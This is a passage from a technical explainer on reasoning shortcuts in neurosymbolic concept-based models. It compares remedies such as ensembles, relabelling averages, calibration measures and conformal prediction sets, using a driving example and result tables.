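When the data cannot determine a concept, developers can make the model show its uncertainty. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026), the output should give equal probability to all readings that cannot be told apart from the data. In the driving example, a user would see "stop, because there is a red light or a pedestrian, 50% each" instead of a confident "red light".

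BEARS, a method from 2024, trains an ensemble of models, encourages them to learn different concepts that all fit the labels, and averages their outputs. With two models, if one reads a pedestrian as a red light and the other reads it correctly, each reading gets a probability of 0.5.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, introduced in 2025, represent this uncertainty in a single model. An extractor that treats the concepts as independent can't, because assigning each a probability of 0.5 also gives "neither" a probability of 0.25. A diffusion model builds the concept values together over several steps, so it can assign 0.5 to "red light only", 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0 to "neither".

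Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf propose an alternative that needs less computation, which is to average one trained model's output over all relabellings that leave the decision unchanged. Swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" is such a relabelling, so the output "red light only" becomes half "red light only" and half "pedestrian only". But if the road has both a red light and a pedestrian, and the model wrongly outputs "red light only", averaging over the swap gives the true combination no probability. They acknowledge that their formula is exact only when the relabellings are symmetries of the data, and that ensembles or more expressive models can cover other cases.

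#### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into groups by their stated confidence:

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose the test scenes contain either a red light or a pedestrian, equally often. The faulty model reports "red light" with a confidence of 1 and is right half the time, so its error is 0.5. An ensemble that gives both readings 0.5 has an error of 0, although it never identifies a single pedestrian. Good calibration therefore tells users when to distrust a concept but does not give the concept its intended meaning.

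Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf report that on digit tasks with known shortcuts, their averaged model was better calibrated than an ensemble trained for diversity. Checking the calibration of concepts requires test images with concept labels.

#### Sets with a coverage guarantee

Users may find a list of candidate answers easier to understand than probabilities. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses *conformal prediction* to produce such lists. The method computes −log p for the true answer on each labelled calibration image, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. With 99 images and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest value becomes the threshold. If the threshold is 2.3, the list for a new image includes every answer with a probability of at least e^−2.3 ≈ 0.10. On average,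 such lists contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, provided the new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

COCOCO makes one list of concept combinations and one of labels, then uses the rule to remove entries without a counterpart in the other list. If the concept list contains "red light only", "pedestrian only" and "neither", and the label list contains only "stop", COCOCO removes "neither". If each list has a 90% target for containing the truth and the rule is correct and complete, the guarantee after this step is 80%, because the truth may be missing from either list.

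The table gives results for DeepProbLog. A single prediction counts as correct only if all its concepts are right.

| Data | Single predictions correct | Candidates before using the rule | Candidates after | Lists containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest X-rays | 47% | 5.3 | 2.9 | 83% |
| restaurant reviews | 18% | 75.1 | 53.5 | 83% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 13% | 100 | 12.1 | 90% |

On the X-rays, a doctor would see about three possible combinations of symptoms instead of one that is wrong more than half the time. But a list of 53 combinations for a restaurant review is hardly usable, so Bortolotti and colleagues offer a version that lets users limit the length. When the X-ray lists were limited to at most five concept candidates and two labels, the concept lists contained the truth 89% of the time.

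For MNIST-EvenOdd, the list before applying the rule contains all 100 pairs of digits. The model had learned its concepts without concept labels and was so often wrong with high confidence that only a complete list could reach the target. The 12 candidates left after applying the rule are all the pairs that add up to one of the listed sums. The result correctly shows that the model's digit readings can't narrow the answer down further.

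The guarantee is an average over all images, so, like concept accuracy, it can hide failures on rare concepts. If pedestrians are rare, the faulty driving model could meet a 90% target for that concept without ever listing a pedestrian as a possibility. The method also needs concept labels for its calibration images. Bortolotti and colleagues give BDD-OIA as an example where computation becomes a bottleneck, since its 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations.

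### Cost, guarantees and evidence

| Remedy | What people supply | What theory guarantees | Results for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| labels for some concepts | annotations for chosen concepts | no shortcuts if labels and rule leave one solution, but training may miss it | digits: F1 of 0.01–0.22 alone |
| prototypes | at least one labelled example per concept | same shortcut count as full labels for those concepts, if images cluster by concept | digits: F1 of 0.95–0.98; driving: 0.16 |
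| Soft-PNet | one labelled image per concept and a list of allowed solutions | none for the trained model | digits: 96% accuracy |
| more tasks, sums or rules | further task labels or expert knowledge | fewer shortcuts, none if one solution remains | digits: 41% to 99.5% accuracy with the differentiable logic method |
| reconstruction or entropy | nothing beyond the usual labels | can penalise merged concepts but not exchanged names | digits: F1 of 0.01–0.55 for each alone |
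| averaging over relabellings | the symmetries of the rule | same decisions, equal probabilities for symmetric readings | digits: better calibrated than an ensemble |
| conformal sets | concept labels for calibration | average coverage on similar data | digits: 90% coverage; X-rays: 83% |

The remedies can also be combined, because annotators can use a model's uncertainty to find where labels would help most. Andolfi and Giunchiglia note that BEARS can be used this way. In the driving example, the ensemble would be uncertain about scenes with a pedestrian and no red light, and labels for those scenes would contradict the shortcut. This works only if the ensemble's members disagree. If they all classify pedestrians as red lights, their average is as confident as a single faulty model, and the uncertainty won't direct annotators to those scenes.
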